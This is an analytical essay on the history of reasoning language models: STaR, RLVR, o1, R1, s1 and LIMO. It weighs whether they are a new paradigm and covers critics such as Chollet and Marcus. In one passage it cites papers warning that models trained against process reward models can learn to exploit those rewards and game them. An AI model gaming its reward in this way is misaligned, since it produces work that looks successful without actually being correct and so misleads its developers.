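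Weak base models cannot explain the whole delay, though. In the 2023 OpenAI study, a verifier found a correct solution for 78.2% of the problems, so the GPT-4 model must have written at least one for each of them. OpenAI therefore had a model that could supply many correct solutions at least 16 months before o1. Lightman and colleagues fine-tuned it on its own correct solutions, much like one round of STaR without hints, but only to teach it a step-by-step format. They called reinforcement learning on the model "a natural next step" and deliberately left it out of the study.

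Longer contexts are a second possible explanation. GPT-J could handle only 2,048 tokens, including the prompt, whereas R1-Zero's accuracy still jumped when DeepSeek raised a token limit that was already 16 times as high. STaR provided little evidence that longer reasoning would help, since its solutions to GSM8K problems usually had as many calculation steps as the human ones, and typically had fewer when the number differed. But those problems need only two to eight steps, so there was little reason to write more. Longer contexts help explain how large the gains eventually became, but not why nobody had shown smaller gains of the same kind on competition problems earlier.

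A third possible explanation for the delay is infrastructure. Singh and colleagues sampled in large batches because constantly generating new solutions took a lot of computation for models with tens or hundreds of billions of parameters. Yet DeepSeek's low cost estimate for R1-Zero and R1 suggests that any large developer with a good base model could have afforded the training. Developers may have lacked know-how more than money. In DeepSeek's tests, PPO worked well only after tuning, so a team that tried this kind of training in 2022 could have used poor settings and wrongly concluded that the approach didn't work.

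A fourth explanation is that pretraining data contained more written-out reasoning by 2024, some of it generated by other models, as with V3-Base. This may help explain how DeepSeek followed o1 so quickly, but it explains o1 itself less well, because the web did not yet contain text from reasoning models like it. To test this explanation, researchers would need to apply the same reinforcement learning to base models that differ only in their pretraining text, and none of these studies did that.

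Some published results also gave researchers reasons to try other methods. RLVR depends on varied samples, but Zelikman and colleagues found that sampling more varied solutions made STaR worse, because more of them reached the right answer by bad reasoning. Singh and colleagues later used varied samples successfully with PaLM 2 and found that hints caused the increase in right answers reached by bad reasoning. In 2023, process reward models, which score each step of a solution, looked more promising than answer checks, but that evidence came from using them to select among finished solutions. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that models trained directly against process reward models can learn to exploit their flaws, and *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) likewise argues that they let models game the reward again, a problem that answer checks had removed.

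The best-supported explanation is that base models were the obstacle in 2022. From 2023 on, engineering difficulty and the choice of research direction are more plausible obstacles, but the evidence for them is circumstantial.

### What the ancestry can settle

This history weakens the case for calling reasoning models a new paradigm based on how developers train them. The training objective was public in 2022, and the training loop is older.

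This history is much weaker evidence about whether the resulting models differ in kind from earlier ones. The same method can fail or succeed depending on scale. STaR, for example, failed with GPT-2 but worked with the larger GPT-J. Expert iteration produced a strong Hex program on a small board, and a version of it with about 100,000 times as much computation produced the best Go program of its time. Knowing that the two programs shared an algorithm would not have been enough to predict how well the second would play. Similarly, R1-Zero's resemblance to STaR leaves open whether far more training on far longer solutions produced new abilities, which only tests of the models can establish.

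## The view that reasoning models are language models and their critics were wrong

Salvatore Sanfilippo argued on antirez in February 2025 that reasoning models are a continuation of language models, based on how the finished models work and how little extra training they seem to need. He was answering critics who had called language models a fundamentally flawed route to useful reasoning and who, once o1 and R1 did well, said that these were "not just LLMs". Sanfilippo considers that claim false and an attempt to rewrite the history of the debate.

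R1 is a decoder-only network, a single stack of layers that predicts the next token, with no symbolic component. Sanfilippo concludes that R1 works in exactly the way the critics had attacked. R1-Zero learned to reason well from rewards alone, and another team got strong results in mathematics by fine-tuning a model on only 1,000 examples. Sanfilippo takes both results as hints that the networks had already learned the representations they needed while learning to predict text. If so, the critics underestimated pretraining as well as the architecture.

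Sanfilippo was harsher in December 2025, when he wrote on antirez that people who credit chain of thought with changing the nature of language models "are lying", because the architecture and "next token target" are the same. That describes how the models generate text, but not what RLVR rewards. In the same post, he wrote that because of RLVR, the supply of text no longer limited scaling, and that he expected better reinforcement learning to be the next big thing in AI. A critic who had predicted only that developers would run out of useful text could agree with most of that.

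### What OpenAI's researchers said

Sanfilippo left o1 and o3 out of his main argument because OpenAI keeps their design private, though he thought they were very likely the same kind of system. The most direct support for this comes from a thread about o3 that Nat McAleese, an OpenAI researcher, posted when the company previewed the model in December 2024. He wrote that o1 "is 'just' a LLM trained with reinforcement learning" and that o3 came from scaling up that training, according to the transcription in *o3 oh my*, a round-up of reactions to the preview.

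McAleese put "just" in quotation marks and called o3's strength very impressive, so he was not playing the model down. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 model shows major gains through reinforcement learning scaling* also reports his explanation that the models use true reinforcement learning, which the article compares to the training of DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo. At the time, Jason Wei, also at OpenAI, called reinforcement learning on chains of thought a "new paradigm". Their descriptions are compatible, because McAleese was describing what the model is and Wei was describing how quickly it can improve.

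Interconnects' *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP* (2024) argues that o1 can work as a language model alone, without being part of a larger system that searches while answering. Interconnects had first guessed that o1 used a verifier to choose among possible next steps, but it came to favor a simpler account in which long reinforcement learning teaches one model to write one long chain of thought. After the o3 preview, Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* (2024) applied the same reasoning to o3's expensive ARC-AGI run. That run averaged about 55,000 tokens for each of the 1,024 samples per puzzle. A sample of that length would have fit within the cap DeepSeek used late in R1-Zero's training, so the run's cost alone is not evidence of a separate search program.

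In July 2025, OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck similarly described the model that had reached gold-medal level on the International Mathematical Olympiad problems as "a next-word prediction machine" that had worked without tools. Simon Willison quoted the description in a Hacker News comment, posting as simonw. Outsiders cannot check any of these statements against a published design, so R1 is the firmer evidence.

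### Strong results from a few worked solutions

If a small amount of ordinary fine-tuning can turn a language model into a reasoning model, the language model probably had most of the ability already. Three results from January and February 2025 are the main evidence for this.

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) started with about 59,000 questions and had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, a reasoning model, write a chain of thought and an answer for each. They removed questions that either of two of Alibaba's Qwen models could solve. From the rest, they picked questions across 50 subjects, favoring those with long chains of thought, until they had 1,000. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a model with 32 billion parameters, to predict the tokens of Gemini's chains of thought and answers. Training took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs.

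They also introduced a technique called budget forcing. When the model is about to end its chain of thought, a program blocks the end marker and adds the word "Wait", so the model continues. In one example, the model first counted two r's in "raspberry", then recounted after the added "Wait" and found three. The technique raised the AIME score from 50.0% to 56.7%, a difference of only two problems out of 30.

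In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the same Qwen model on 817 examples selected from tens of millions of candidate problems. For its own distillation, DeepSeek fine-tuned a Qwen model of the same size on about 800,000 examples, without any reinforcement learning on that model. The table gives percentage scores on AIME 2024, 500 problems from MATH, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

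| Model | Examples | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, as reported in *s1* | – | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| s1 without budget forcing | 1,000 | 50.0 | 92.6 | 56.6 |
| s1 with budget forcing | 1,000 | 56.7 | 93.0 | 59.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, as reported in *LIMO* | – | 16.5 | 79.4 | 48.0 |
| LIMO | 817 | 57.1 | 94.8 | 66.7 |
| R1 distilled into a 32B Qwen model | 800,000 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
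| o1-preview | not public | 44.6 | 85.5 | 73.3 |

The two reports give different starting scores for the same Qwen model, which shows how much the testing procedure matters on an exam this small. Ye and colleagues averaged 16 random attempts at each AIME problem, while Muennighoff and colleagues generally took the model's single most likely answer.

A thousand solutions are far too few to teach a model competition mathematics from scratch. Those in the s1 set were not reliably correct either, and an automatic grader accepted only 53.6% of them. The model probably learned habits from the solutions, such as writing at length and checking intermediate results, and applied them to mathematics it had already learned. LIMO's gains also carried over to Chinese, though none of its training problems were in that language. Its score on a Chinese high-school competition rose from 27.3% to 75.4%.

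Muennighoff and colleagues hypothesize that the ability to reason "is already present" in the model after pretraining and that fine-tuning "just activates it". *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) states this more firmly, describing the 1,000-example result as "revealing that reasoning capability is latent in pretrained weights".

The best support for crediting pretraining comes from *LIMO*, which compares two Qwen models fine-tuned on the same 817 examples. The models had the same architecture and number of parameters, but the older one's pretraining data included less high-quality material on mathematics and code. The older model reached only 10.0% on the AIME, compared with 57.1% for the newer one, so the examples were useful only to a model that had already learned enough in pretraining.

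However, this comparison does not isolate the effect of pretraining. Both Qwen models were chat models, which their developer had trained to answer questions after pretraining, and that training may also have differed. The same problem affects the s1 result. Neither study shows how training on 1,000 examples would affect a network that had only learned to predict text.

A small training set also accounts for only part of the gain. Relative to the starting scores in *s1*, training on 1,000 examples raised AIME scores about half as much as DeepSeek's 800,000 examples did, and MATH scores more than four fifths as much. Muennighoff and colleagues left open whether 1,000 examples could ever match DeepSeek's result.

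### Who wrote the examples

The worked solutions came mostly from models already good at reasoning. DeepSeek trained R1 by reinforcement learning, and Google likely trained Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking in a comparable way, according to The Decoder. A small set of examples may therefore pass on habits that another model acquired through a long run of reinforcement learning. If so, s1 and LIMO show that a model can copy these habits from a few examples, but not how hard it was to find them.

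The scores that Muennighoff and colleagues collected fit this explanation. The table compares several 32-billion-parameter models with the "teacher" models that wrote their training examples.

| Model | Teacher | Teacher's AIME score | Examples | Model's AIME score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sky-T1 | QwQ-32B-preview | 50.0 | 17,000 | 43.3 |
| s1 without budget forcing | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 60.0 | 1,000 | 50.0 |
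| s1's full set of questions | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 60.0 | 59,000 | 53.3 |
| Bespoke-32B | R1 | 79.8 | 17,000 | 63.3 |
| R1 distilled into Qwen | R1 | 79.8 | 800,000 | 72.6 |

Students trained by better teacher models performed better, but none matched its teacher. With Gemini as the teacher, a student trained on 59 times as many examples solved one more problem. Switching to R1 made a larger difference, although the questions changed too. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) records that the s1 team replaced Gemini's solutions with R1's for a later version, s1.1. The team describes s1.1 as better than the original.

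Ye and colleagues also fine-tuned their Qwen model on two much larger sets. The model's AIME score, originally 16.5%, fell to 6.5% after training on 100,000 conventional step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems, but rose to 50.2% after training on 114,000 solutions written by R1. The sets also contain different problems, so authorship may not explain the whole gap. But if the model needed only a reminder to use what it knew, training on 100,000 worked solutions should not have lowered its score.

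Ye and colleagues attribute the drop to uncurated solutions, and they tested the effect of quality separately. They sorted solutions to 500 problems into five grades by the quality of the reasoning, regardless of source, and trained a model on each grade. The model trained on the best grade scored about 15 percentage points higher on the AIME than the one trained on the worst. Some of the solutions were official ones or came from human experts, and others came from R1, a distilled version of R1 and a conventional Qwen model. But they do not report where the solutions in each grade came from, and one of their criteria was thorough self-checking, which became much more common in R1-Zero's output during reinforcement learning.

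A cleaner test would compare long, self-checking solutions written by people with solutions to the same problems from a model trained by reinforcement learning. OpenAI seems to have tried something similar. In a statement that Interconnects quotes, the company recalls that a model trained by reinforcement learning to improve its own chains of thought could "do even better" than one trained on chains written by people, but it gives no figures there.

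Distillation from R1 raises the same difficulty for Sanfilippo's argument. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) notes that DeepSeek's distilled models did better than small models it trained directly with the same reinforcement learning. Pretraining had evidently prepared the small models to learn reasoning by imitating R1's solutions, but not to find equally good reasoning through their own trial and error. More reinforcement learning might have narrowed the gap.

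Sanfilippo's best reply is R1-Zero, which had no teacher during its reinforcement learning. The habits R1 passed on to smaller models originally came from training an ordinary base model with a check on its answers. The origin of the examples therefore weakens s1 and LIMO as evidence that reinforcement learning adds little, but not the claim that strong reasoning can grow out of a language model. Direct comparisons of base models with their trained versions are a better test of how much reasoning ability the base models already had.

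### How much a shared architecture settles

Networks with the same architecture can have very different abilities. A copy of R1 with random parameters would write gibberish. V3-Base and R1-Zero share an architecture, but their AIME scores differ by 62 percentage points. The two Qwen models in *LIMO* differ by 47 points after identical fine-tuning. Sanfilippo's description of R1 is accurate, but if "new in kind" refers to abilities, it doesn't settle whether R1 qualifies.

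In a post that *o3 oh my* reproduces, the researcher known as Davidad noted that transformers, the type of network behind all these models, are Turing-complete if they can use the chain of thought as a memory tape. This means they can in principle carry out any computation, given enough time and memory. He concluded that even a system that relied on tree search could be distilled into a single network. The architecture therefore rules out very few of the procedures that a model might have learned.

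Architecture is a fair test only of claims about architecture. R1's architecture can't settle whether critics were right to doubt that predicting human text would be enough, because R1 was also trained by reinforcement learning.

Sanfilippo's complaint about terminology has merit apart from this. If critics stop calling a network a language model as soon as it passes a test, no result can count against their claim that language models will fail it. But supporters can protect their own forecasts in the same way, by applying the term to any transformer that writes text, however it was trained. In his February post, Sanfilippo names no critics and quotes no earlier forecasts, so the post cannot show that anyone changed position. Whether anyone did depends on what particular critics had written before o1.

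## The view that reinforcement learning opened a new stage of AI

Sanfilippo welcomed o1 and R1 as further successes for language models. Amodei and several OpenAI researchers also welcomed them, but believed developers had found a new way to improve AI, with its own room for growth. David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading researchers in reinforcement learning, set a stricter standard for a new stage, which reasoning models only partly meet.

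### The curves and scores in the o1 announcement

OpenAI claimed that o1 improves with more compute, both in training and while answering. It based this claim on two scatter plots of single-attempt accuracy on the AIME. The compute axes were logarithmic, so each equal step multiplies the compute by the same factor. If accuracy rises by 10 percentage points for every tenfold increase in compute, for example, a gain of 30 points takes 1,000 times as much compute.

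OpenAI labeled these axes only as compute on a log scale, without units, so outsiders cannot work out how much compute a given gain required, or whether compute was better used for training or for answering. The curves also cover just one mathematics exam. OpenAI wrote that the constraints on scaling this approach "differ substantially" from those on pretraining, but did not name them.

The table gives OpenAI's main results from September 2024. All are percentages for single attempts, except the Codeforces ratings, which come from simulated programming contests and work like chess ratings. MMLU tests knowledge in 57 subjects.

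| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 9.3 | 44.6 | 74.4 |
| GPQA Diamond | 50.6 | 73.3 | 77.3 |
| – physics questions | 59.5 | 89.4 | 92.8 |
| – chemistry questions | 40.2 | 59.9 | 64.7 |
| – biology questions | 61.6 | 65.9 | 69.2 |
| MMLU | 88.0 | 92.3 | 90.8 |
| Codeforces rating | 808 | 1,258 | 1,673 |

The Codeforces ratings put GPT-4o ahead of 11% of human competitors and o1 ahead of 89%. On GPQA Diamond, o1 also outscored experts with PhDs whom OpenAI had recruited, though the company cautioned that this did not make o1 more capable than a PhD in all respects. The gains were uneven. They were much larger in physics than in biology, perhaps because the physics questions require more calculation. (The 9.3% for GPT-4o comes from the announcement's appendix, while the main text gives 12%.)

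OpenAI ran o1 at its highest test-time compute setting, so the comparison with GPT-4o was uneven. However, extra compute spent on repeated attempts would not have raised GPT-4o's score to o1's. GPT-4o scored only 13.4% on the AIME when OpenAI took its most common answer among 64 attempts. The same procedure raised o1's score to 83%, and picking the best of 1,000 attempts with a learned scoring function raised it to 93%.

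The team that built o1 cared less about these scores than about the slopes of the two curves. In an interview soon after the release, Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, Akkaya called the model "fundamentally different from what we're used to with LLMs". Brown said people had worried that AI would plateau because pretraining was becoming so expensive, and that o1 gave developers another dimension to scale, which they had barely begun to use.

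### Brown's argument from poker and Go

Brown came to this view through games. In 2015, he and his colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University entered a poker program, Claudico, in an 80,000-hand match against four top professionals. Brown recounts in *RL for LLMs*, a 2026 Stanford lecture, that Claudico lost by 9.1 big blinds per 100 hands. A big blind is one of the game's forced bets.

In *AI Won't Plateau*, a TED talk recorded in October 2024, Brown used his poker research to argue for o1. According to an AI-written summary by TwinMind, his program had made each decision in about 10 milliseconds, while the professionals spent longer on hard ones. Brown then found that letting a bot think for 20 seconds per hand helped as much as making its model 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer. He first suspected a bug, because in three years of doctoral work he had managed to scale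 up his models only about 100-fold.

A hand contains at least one decision, so 20 seconds is at most a 2,000-fold increase in thinking time. In this game, thinking longer was therefore a far more efficient way to improve than building a larger model. Brown's team redesigned the program around this finding, and in 2017 it beat four top professionals over 120,000 hands.

Brown makes the same point about Go. AlphaGo took about 30 seconds per move, and without that time it played noticeably worse than the best humans. While at Meta's AI lab FAIR, Brown told Imbue in an interview that developers of language models were scaling up training while the compute spent on each answer stayed fixed. AlphaGo's search method would not work in poker, so he wanted a way of thinking longer that worked for many kinds of problems. He regards o1's chain of thought as such a method.

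The analogy is limited because a Go or poker program has the rules and can calculate where a move leads, whereas a language model answering a question about history has no such simulator. Brown told Sequoia Capital that longer thinking helps most when a right answer is easier to recognize than to find, which is also how he explains o1's strength in science and mathematics. Checking a finished sudoku, for example, is easier than solving one. Thinking longer about the capital of Bhutan does not help someone who never learned it.

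Notes on a 2025 interview with Brown, in Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, equate one unit of test-time compute with making a model 1,000 to 10,000 times larger. The ratio cannot be the same for solving a sudoku and recalling a capital city, so this is at best a rule of thumb for problems where more thinking helps.

The kind of extra thinking matters too. Brown notes in his lecture that majority voting, which samples many answers and picks the most common one, raised the score of Google's Minerva language model on the MATH benchmark from 33.6% to 50.3%, but the benefit leveled off before 100 samples. In a longer chain of thought, a model can build on its earlier work, which it cannot do across separate attempts.

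In the same lecture, he describes how the time OpenAI's systems spend on a problem has grown. o1 worked for seconds, o3 for minutes, and the model that reached gold-medal level on the International Mathematical Olympiad problems for hours. Scaffolds, which are programs that call a model many times and organize its work, now run for days or weeks. These times are not directly comparable, because a scaffold's running time depends on the surrounding software as well as on the model. They also do not show how much each extra hour improves the result. Brown accepts that returns diminish and recommends that researchers plot scores against compute or time instead of publishing a single number.

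### Strategies that people could not write down

Brown's argument is about how much a model thinks. In his December 2025 review, Karpathy instead considers how reasoning models acquire their strategies, and argues that earlier training methods would have had great difficulty producing them. A developer needs examples of a strategy to teach it by imitation, but nobody knows which chains of thought suit a language model best or how it should recover from a mistake. Under RLVR, the model learns this by trial and error.

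Hunter Lightman spent most of two and a half years at OpenAI trying to make language models better at mathematics, partly with systems built for that purpose. He told Sequoia Capital that he had not expected an autoregressive model to notice an error, go back and try something else. Then an early model developed on the way to o1 outscored all the earlier systems and did this in its chains of thought. Brown recalled that the team had discussed at length how to produce such behavior, then got it by letting the model think for longer, which they had tried as a baseline.

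These recollections come from people who built the product, but they are consistent with Singh and colleagues' finding that models learned more from their own correct solutions than from human ones.

Karpathy also considers RLVR a new stage because of where companies spent their compute. He writes that RLVR improved models so much for the money that it took up compute meant for pretraining, and that most of the progress of 2025 came from longer reinforcement learning on models of about the same size. Developers seldom publish how they divide their compute, so this is more an informed judgment than a measurement. He also uses "paradigm changes" loosely, since his list of them includes a code editor and an image generator.

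Karpathy says he lost trust in benchmarks in 2025 because a program can almost always check their answers, which lets developers build similar tasks and train on them. This concern applies to the o1 results.

### The argument for general readers

The writer Benjamin Todd presented the case to a wider public in early 2025. He argued that AI had been entering a new paradigm in 2024, just as many people declared a plateau. He also argued that a shortage of data would not limit the new paradigm, because each model's correct solutions could be used to train the next, as in expert iteration. He estimated that DeepSeek's reinforcement learning had cost about $1 million and that large companies could therefore afford to spend 1,000 times as much.

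This loop removes the need for people to write solutions, but it still needs problems with checkable answers at each new level of difficulty. Todd also overstates the quality of the data when he treats solutions with correct answers as examples of good reasoning, since STaR's filter let bad arguments through. He expected slower progress in areas like business strategy, where the reward is noisier.

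### Silver and Sutton's higher standard

Silver led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, and Sutton won the 2024 Turing Award for his part in founding modern reinforcement learning. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, divide recent AI into three periods. In the era of simulation, programs mastered games by trial and error. In the era of human data, language models gained much broader abilities by imitating people, but they lost the capacity to discover knowledge for themselves. In the coming era of experience, AI systems will learn mainly from the consequences of their own actions. Silver and Sutton expect such systems to differ from today's in four ways:

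- They will learn over one long stream of experience, instead of treating each conversation separately.
- They will act on and observe the world directly, not only through text exchanged with people.
- Their rewards will come from measured results, such as a patient's heart rate or a material's strength, and not from a person's opinion of a proposed action.
- They will plan and reason in ways that need not resemble human thought.

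Silver and Sutton only partly count reasoning models as part of this era. They write that the transition "may have already started" and give as examples DeepSeek's work and AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that writes proofs in a formal language. AlphaProof started with about 100,000 human proofs and then generated 100 million more by interacting with a program that checks them. Yet Silver and Sutton also call the new era "imminent", implying that it had not yet arrived. They place language models' reasoning methods in the era of human data, because developers designed these methods to imitate human thought or to match answers from human experts. They warn that an agent without grounding in the real world will become "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

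R1-Zero only partly meets their standard. It learned from results, and the reward it got from running its code on test cases was close to a reward from the environment. But each problem was a separate episode, and the model acted only by writing text. Its mixing of English and Chinese was only a small departure from how humans write.

Silver has since left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, which pursues this program. *Learning from experience* (2026) gives the reported size of the company's first funding round as about $1 billion.

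Sutton is more critical of language models in his later interviews than in the essay with Silver. In *Richard Sutton* (September 2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him why reinforcement learning on top of a language model was not a promising direction, given its success on olympiad problems. Sutton replied that mathematics differs from the physical world, which has to be learned by acting in it and seeing what happens. In mathematics, he said, working out the consequences of assumptions is a form of planning, and a model can have the goal of finding a proof. He thus granted that reasoning models have a real goal in mathematics but denied that their success there shows how to extend them to everything else.

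He has also objected that language models stop learning. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, recorded after the two men founded the company Oak Lab, Sutton says that the models' weights, the parameters set in training, never change while people use them. This is true of R1, which learned from its successes during training but does not learn from its users. Sutton also calls training on synthetic data "a big mistake". Javed objects that people must still decide which data is good. This objection applies less strongly to RLVR, because the model writes the solutions but people choose the problems and the checks.

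### Does learning from results escape human text?

Brown, Karpathy, Todd, Silver and Sutton share the premise that a system rewarded for results can go beyond the people it might have imitated. The main objection is that a reward can only reinforce solutions the reasoning model writes, and at the start of training those are the kinds that human text has made likely. Suppose a problem needs an idea that the base model would produce once in a billion attempts. If DeepSeek had used R1-Zero's entire training run of about 5.3 million solutions on that problem, the idea would have had about a 0.5% chance of appearing, unless training on other problems had made it more likely.

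The supporters' best argument is that each reinforced success changes what the model tries next, so solving easier problems can bring harder ones within reach. In STaR, for example, the model progressed from shorter sums to longer ones. A similar progression might take a model far beyond its original abilities, if developers can supply problems of intermediate difficulty.

Both sides cite game-playing programs as precedents. Brown notes that AlphaGo first learned from human games, and he thinks researchers who came to see this as an impurity overlooked the power of training on large amounts of data. According to the notes in Latent Space, he also thinks reasoning training could have worked only after GPT-4, because it needs a strong base model. Sutton draws the opposite lesson from AlphaGo's successor AlphaZero, which used no human games and played much better. He told Patel that starting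 from human knowledge isn't necessarily harmful in principle but "has always turned out to be bad" in practice, because researchers become attached to it.

Patel replied in a later episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast that imitation can prepare a model to learn from real results, much as fossil fuels powered a civilization without being its permanent source of energy. He has the stronger case in mathematics. When two copies of a Go program play each other, one wins even if both move at random, so the program can start learning without human examples. But random text almost never solves an olympiad problem, and even AlphaProof began with human proofs.

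Both camps also appeal to Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), which argues that general methods that can use more computation eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge. Brown ends his lecture by quoting it, and *o1 a technical primer* presents o1's test-time curve as a new instance of the lesson. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that language models are both a positive and a negative example, because they made enormous scaling possible but will be held back by the limits of their training text. Reinforcement learning removes that limit only if the trained model can solve problems that its base model would fail even after a very large number of attempts.

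## How Chollet, Marcus and LeCun restated their critiques after o1 and o3

Sanfilippo accused critics of redefining "language model" to avoid admitting that their forecast had failed, but did not name any of them. Three prominent critics published their views before and after OpenAI released o1 in September 2024. François Chollet devised the ARC-AGI puzzles. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and author, has long argued that neural networks need to work alongside symbolic rules. Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks and was Meta's chief AI scientist until he left to start AMI Labs.

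One way to test whether a critic moved the goalposts is to check what his earlier statements implied about reinforcement learning on top of a language model. The charge holds if he ruled out that it would work and later treated its success as irrelevant to his claim. If he predicted that it would work, he deserves credit. If he ignored the possibility, the success of o1 does little to confirm or refute him.

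### Chollet before o1

In June 2024, Chollet explained to Patel, in *Francois Chollet, Mike Knoop*, why he expected language models to fall short of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as the ability to master any new task quickly from very little data. He said that a language model stores a huge number of small procedures, or programs, learned from human text, and that it responds to a prompt by retrieving and applying the program that fits best.

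Chollet's example was the Caesar cipher, which encodes a message by shifting every letter a fixed number of places. He said that language models could handle shifts of three or five, which are common in online examples, but failed with a shift of nine. A model that had learned the general procedure would handle them all equally well. He also dismissed GSM8K as a memorization test, because a model can solve its problems by recognizing a familiar type and inserting new numbers.

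Each ARC puzzle has its own rule, so the solver has to assemble a new program from familiar pieces. Chollet was "pretty skeptical" that a language model would score 80% within a year. If one did, he said, AI would "quite possibly" be on track for AGI, though he wanted to see that score from a model not trained with the test in mind.

Patel then described an idea popular among believers in scaling, which was to use reinforcement learning to encourage chains of reasoning that ended in correct answers. OpenAI would release something very close to this three months later. Chollet doubted the idea but did not rule it out, calling it "an empirical question". His intuition was that the architecture for deliberate reasoning was "the hard part" and that scaling up a model's memory was the easy part.

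Elsewhere in the interview he was less open. He called a neural network "a big parametric curve" that can generalize only to cases close to its training data, and said that broader generalization required a different type of model. He proposed a program that searches through combinations of logical operations, using neural networks to suggest what to try next and to assess the progress so far. A network trained by reinforcement learning is still a parametric curve, so his argument, taken literally, implies that such training could not produce broad generalization by itself.

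Chollet did accept that a language model could exceed these limits in one way, by updating its weights on each new problem. A small model built by Jack Cole had scored 35% on ARC after training on millions of generated puzzles and then fine-tuning on each test puzzle. Chollet said such a model scores only 1% or 2% without the fine-tuning on test puzzles. He objected partly to the usual practice of keeping a language model's weights fixed during use. R1's weights are also fixed during use, although its chain of thought lets it adapt to a problem in a weaker way.

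### Chollet's reading of o3

The table gives the scores ARC Prize measured for the o3 preview in December 2024. ARC Prize later estimated the costs from the price of a related model, o3-pro.

| ARC-AGI-1 puzzles | Samples per puzzle | Score | Estimated cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-private set (100) | 6 | 75.7% | $26 |
| Semi-private set (100) | 1,024 | 87.5% | $4,560 |
| Public evaluation set (400) | 6 | 82.8% | $167 |
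| Public evaluation set (400) | 1,024 | 91.5% | $1,900 |

The semi-private results are the better evidence, because public puzzles can end up in a model's training data.

In his essay for ARC Prize, Chollet summarized how earlier language models worked as "memorize, fetch, apply" and concluded that o3 had gone beyond this. He thought o3 searched through possible chains of thought, each of which worked as a program in ordinary language, while a second model judged how promising they were, and he described the result as "new territory".

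Chollet's forecast about the 80% mark failed within about six months if o3 counts as a language model. He described o3 as a language model guiding a search, which is close to the hybrid he had proposed in June. If that description is right, he can reasonably claim to have predicted the kind of system that would succeed. But he was guessing about how o3 worked, and McAleese attributed o3 to scaled-up reinforcement learning. If o3 was a single network writing chains of thought, it did what Chollet had said would take a different type of model.

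Chollet listed several caveats. Because o3's supposed programs were text, it could not run them on a puzzle to see whether they worked, and a model used to evaluate them instead may be inaccurate on unfamiliar problems. Paying a person to solve a puzzle would cost about $5. A combination of low-compute, specialized programs from an ARC competition had reached 81% on a private set of puzzles, so a high score did not require a general system. He also expected o3 to score below 30% on ARC-AGI-2, an upcoming harder set.

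OpenAI had also trained o3 on three quarters of the public training puzzles. In June, Chollet had warned that a developer could reach a high score through memorization by training on millions or billions of similar puzzles. The public training set contains only a few hundred, so training on it is not what he warned about. But OpenAI gave no further details, so outsiders cannot rule out that it also generated its own puzzles.

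In a January 2025 post quoted by Willison, Chollet wrote that passing ARC-AGI-1 shows "non-zero fluid intelligence" but reveals little about how intelligent a system is. Fluid intelligence is the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. In a June 2024 interview, he had thought that a score of 80% might put AI on track for AGI, though he also said the benchmark was imperfect. So he gave a passing score less weight after o3 but did not reverse his view of what the puzzles measure.

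### Chollet on later models

During 2025, Chollet directed his criticism mainly at pretraining. In *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, the abstract of a conference talk, Chollet (2025) wrote, "Large-scale pretraining has plateaued on true generalization." The Decoder reports that he contrasted GPT-4.5, which scored far below people on ARC, with systems that adapt to a problem while working on it. GPT-4.5 was larger than OpenAI's earlier models but had no reasoning training, so its weak result supports his claim that a bigger pretrained model would not be enough.

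*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, January 2026) named the "refinement loop" as the main theme of work on the puzzles in 2025. In a refinement loop, a system repeatedly improves a program for one task. This resembles the search that Chollet recommended in 2024 more closely than a single chain of thought does.

Chollet's 2026 interview with Fast Company Middle East is harder to reconcile with his essay on o3. He said current AI models struggled with ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple video games without instructions, because they were "reliant on memorization and retrieval" and therefore lost in a game they had never seen. He had given the same explanation before o1, but now he applied it to a generation of models that included reasoning models. He could argue that o3 had shown only a little adaptability and that an interactive game demands much more, but that would be a different diagnosis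 from reliance on memory.

In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on these games under ARC Prize's standard conditions, and 99.9% when it could use OpenAI's system for preserving its earlier reasoning. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, an ARC Prize post that Chollet reviewed before publication, described a "step-function change" in capability. The model had turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking objects and planning moves. Retrieval alone poorly explains that behavior, but ARC Prize did not report whether OpenAI had trained Astra on similar games, which would matter by Chollet's 2024 standard.

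In the same post, ARC Prize acknowledged that one of its predictions had failed. It had expected AI to need more actions than people to work out a game, but Astra, running with OpenAI's system, used fewer than the median person on 96% of levels. The foundation still declined to call Astra AGI, because the games have fixed rules and goals and lack the complexity of the real world. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* quotes co-founder Mike Knoop, who likewise wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". This is consistent with ARC Prize's statement when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI.

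### Marcus's wall

In his best-known critique, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, 2022), Marcus argued that the observed link between a model's size and its performance was not a law of nature and might already be weakening for truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. He proposed combining neural networks with symbol manipulation, which applies exact rules to symbols, as in algebra. A rule such as *x* = *y* + 2 works for any value of *y*, even one the system has never seen.

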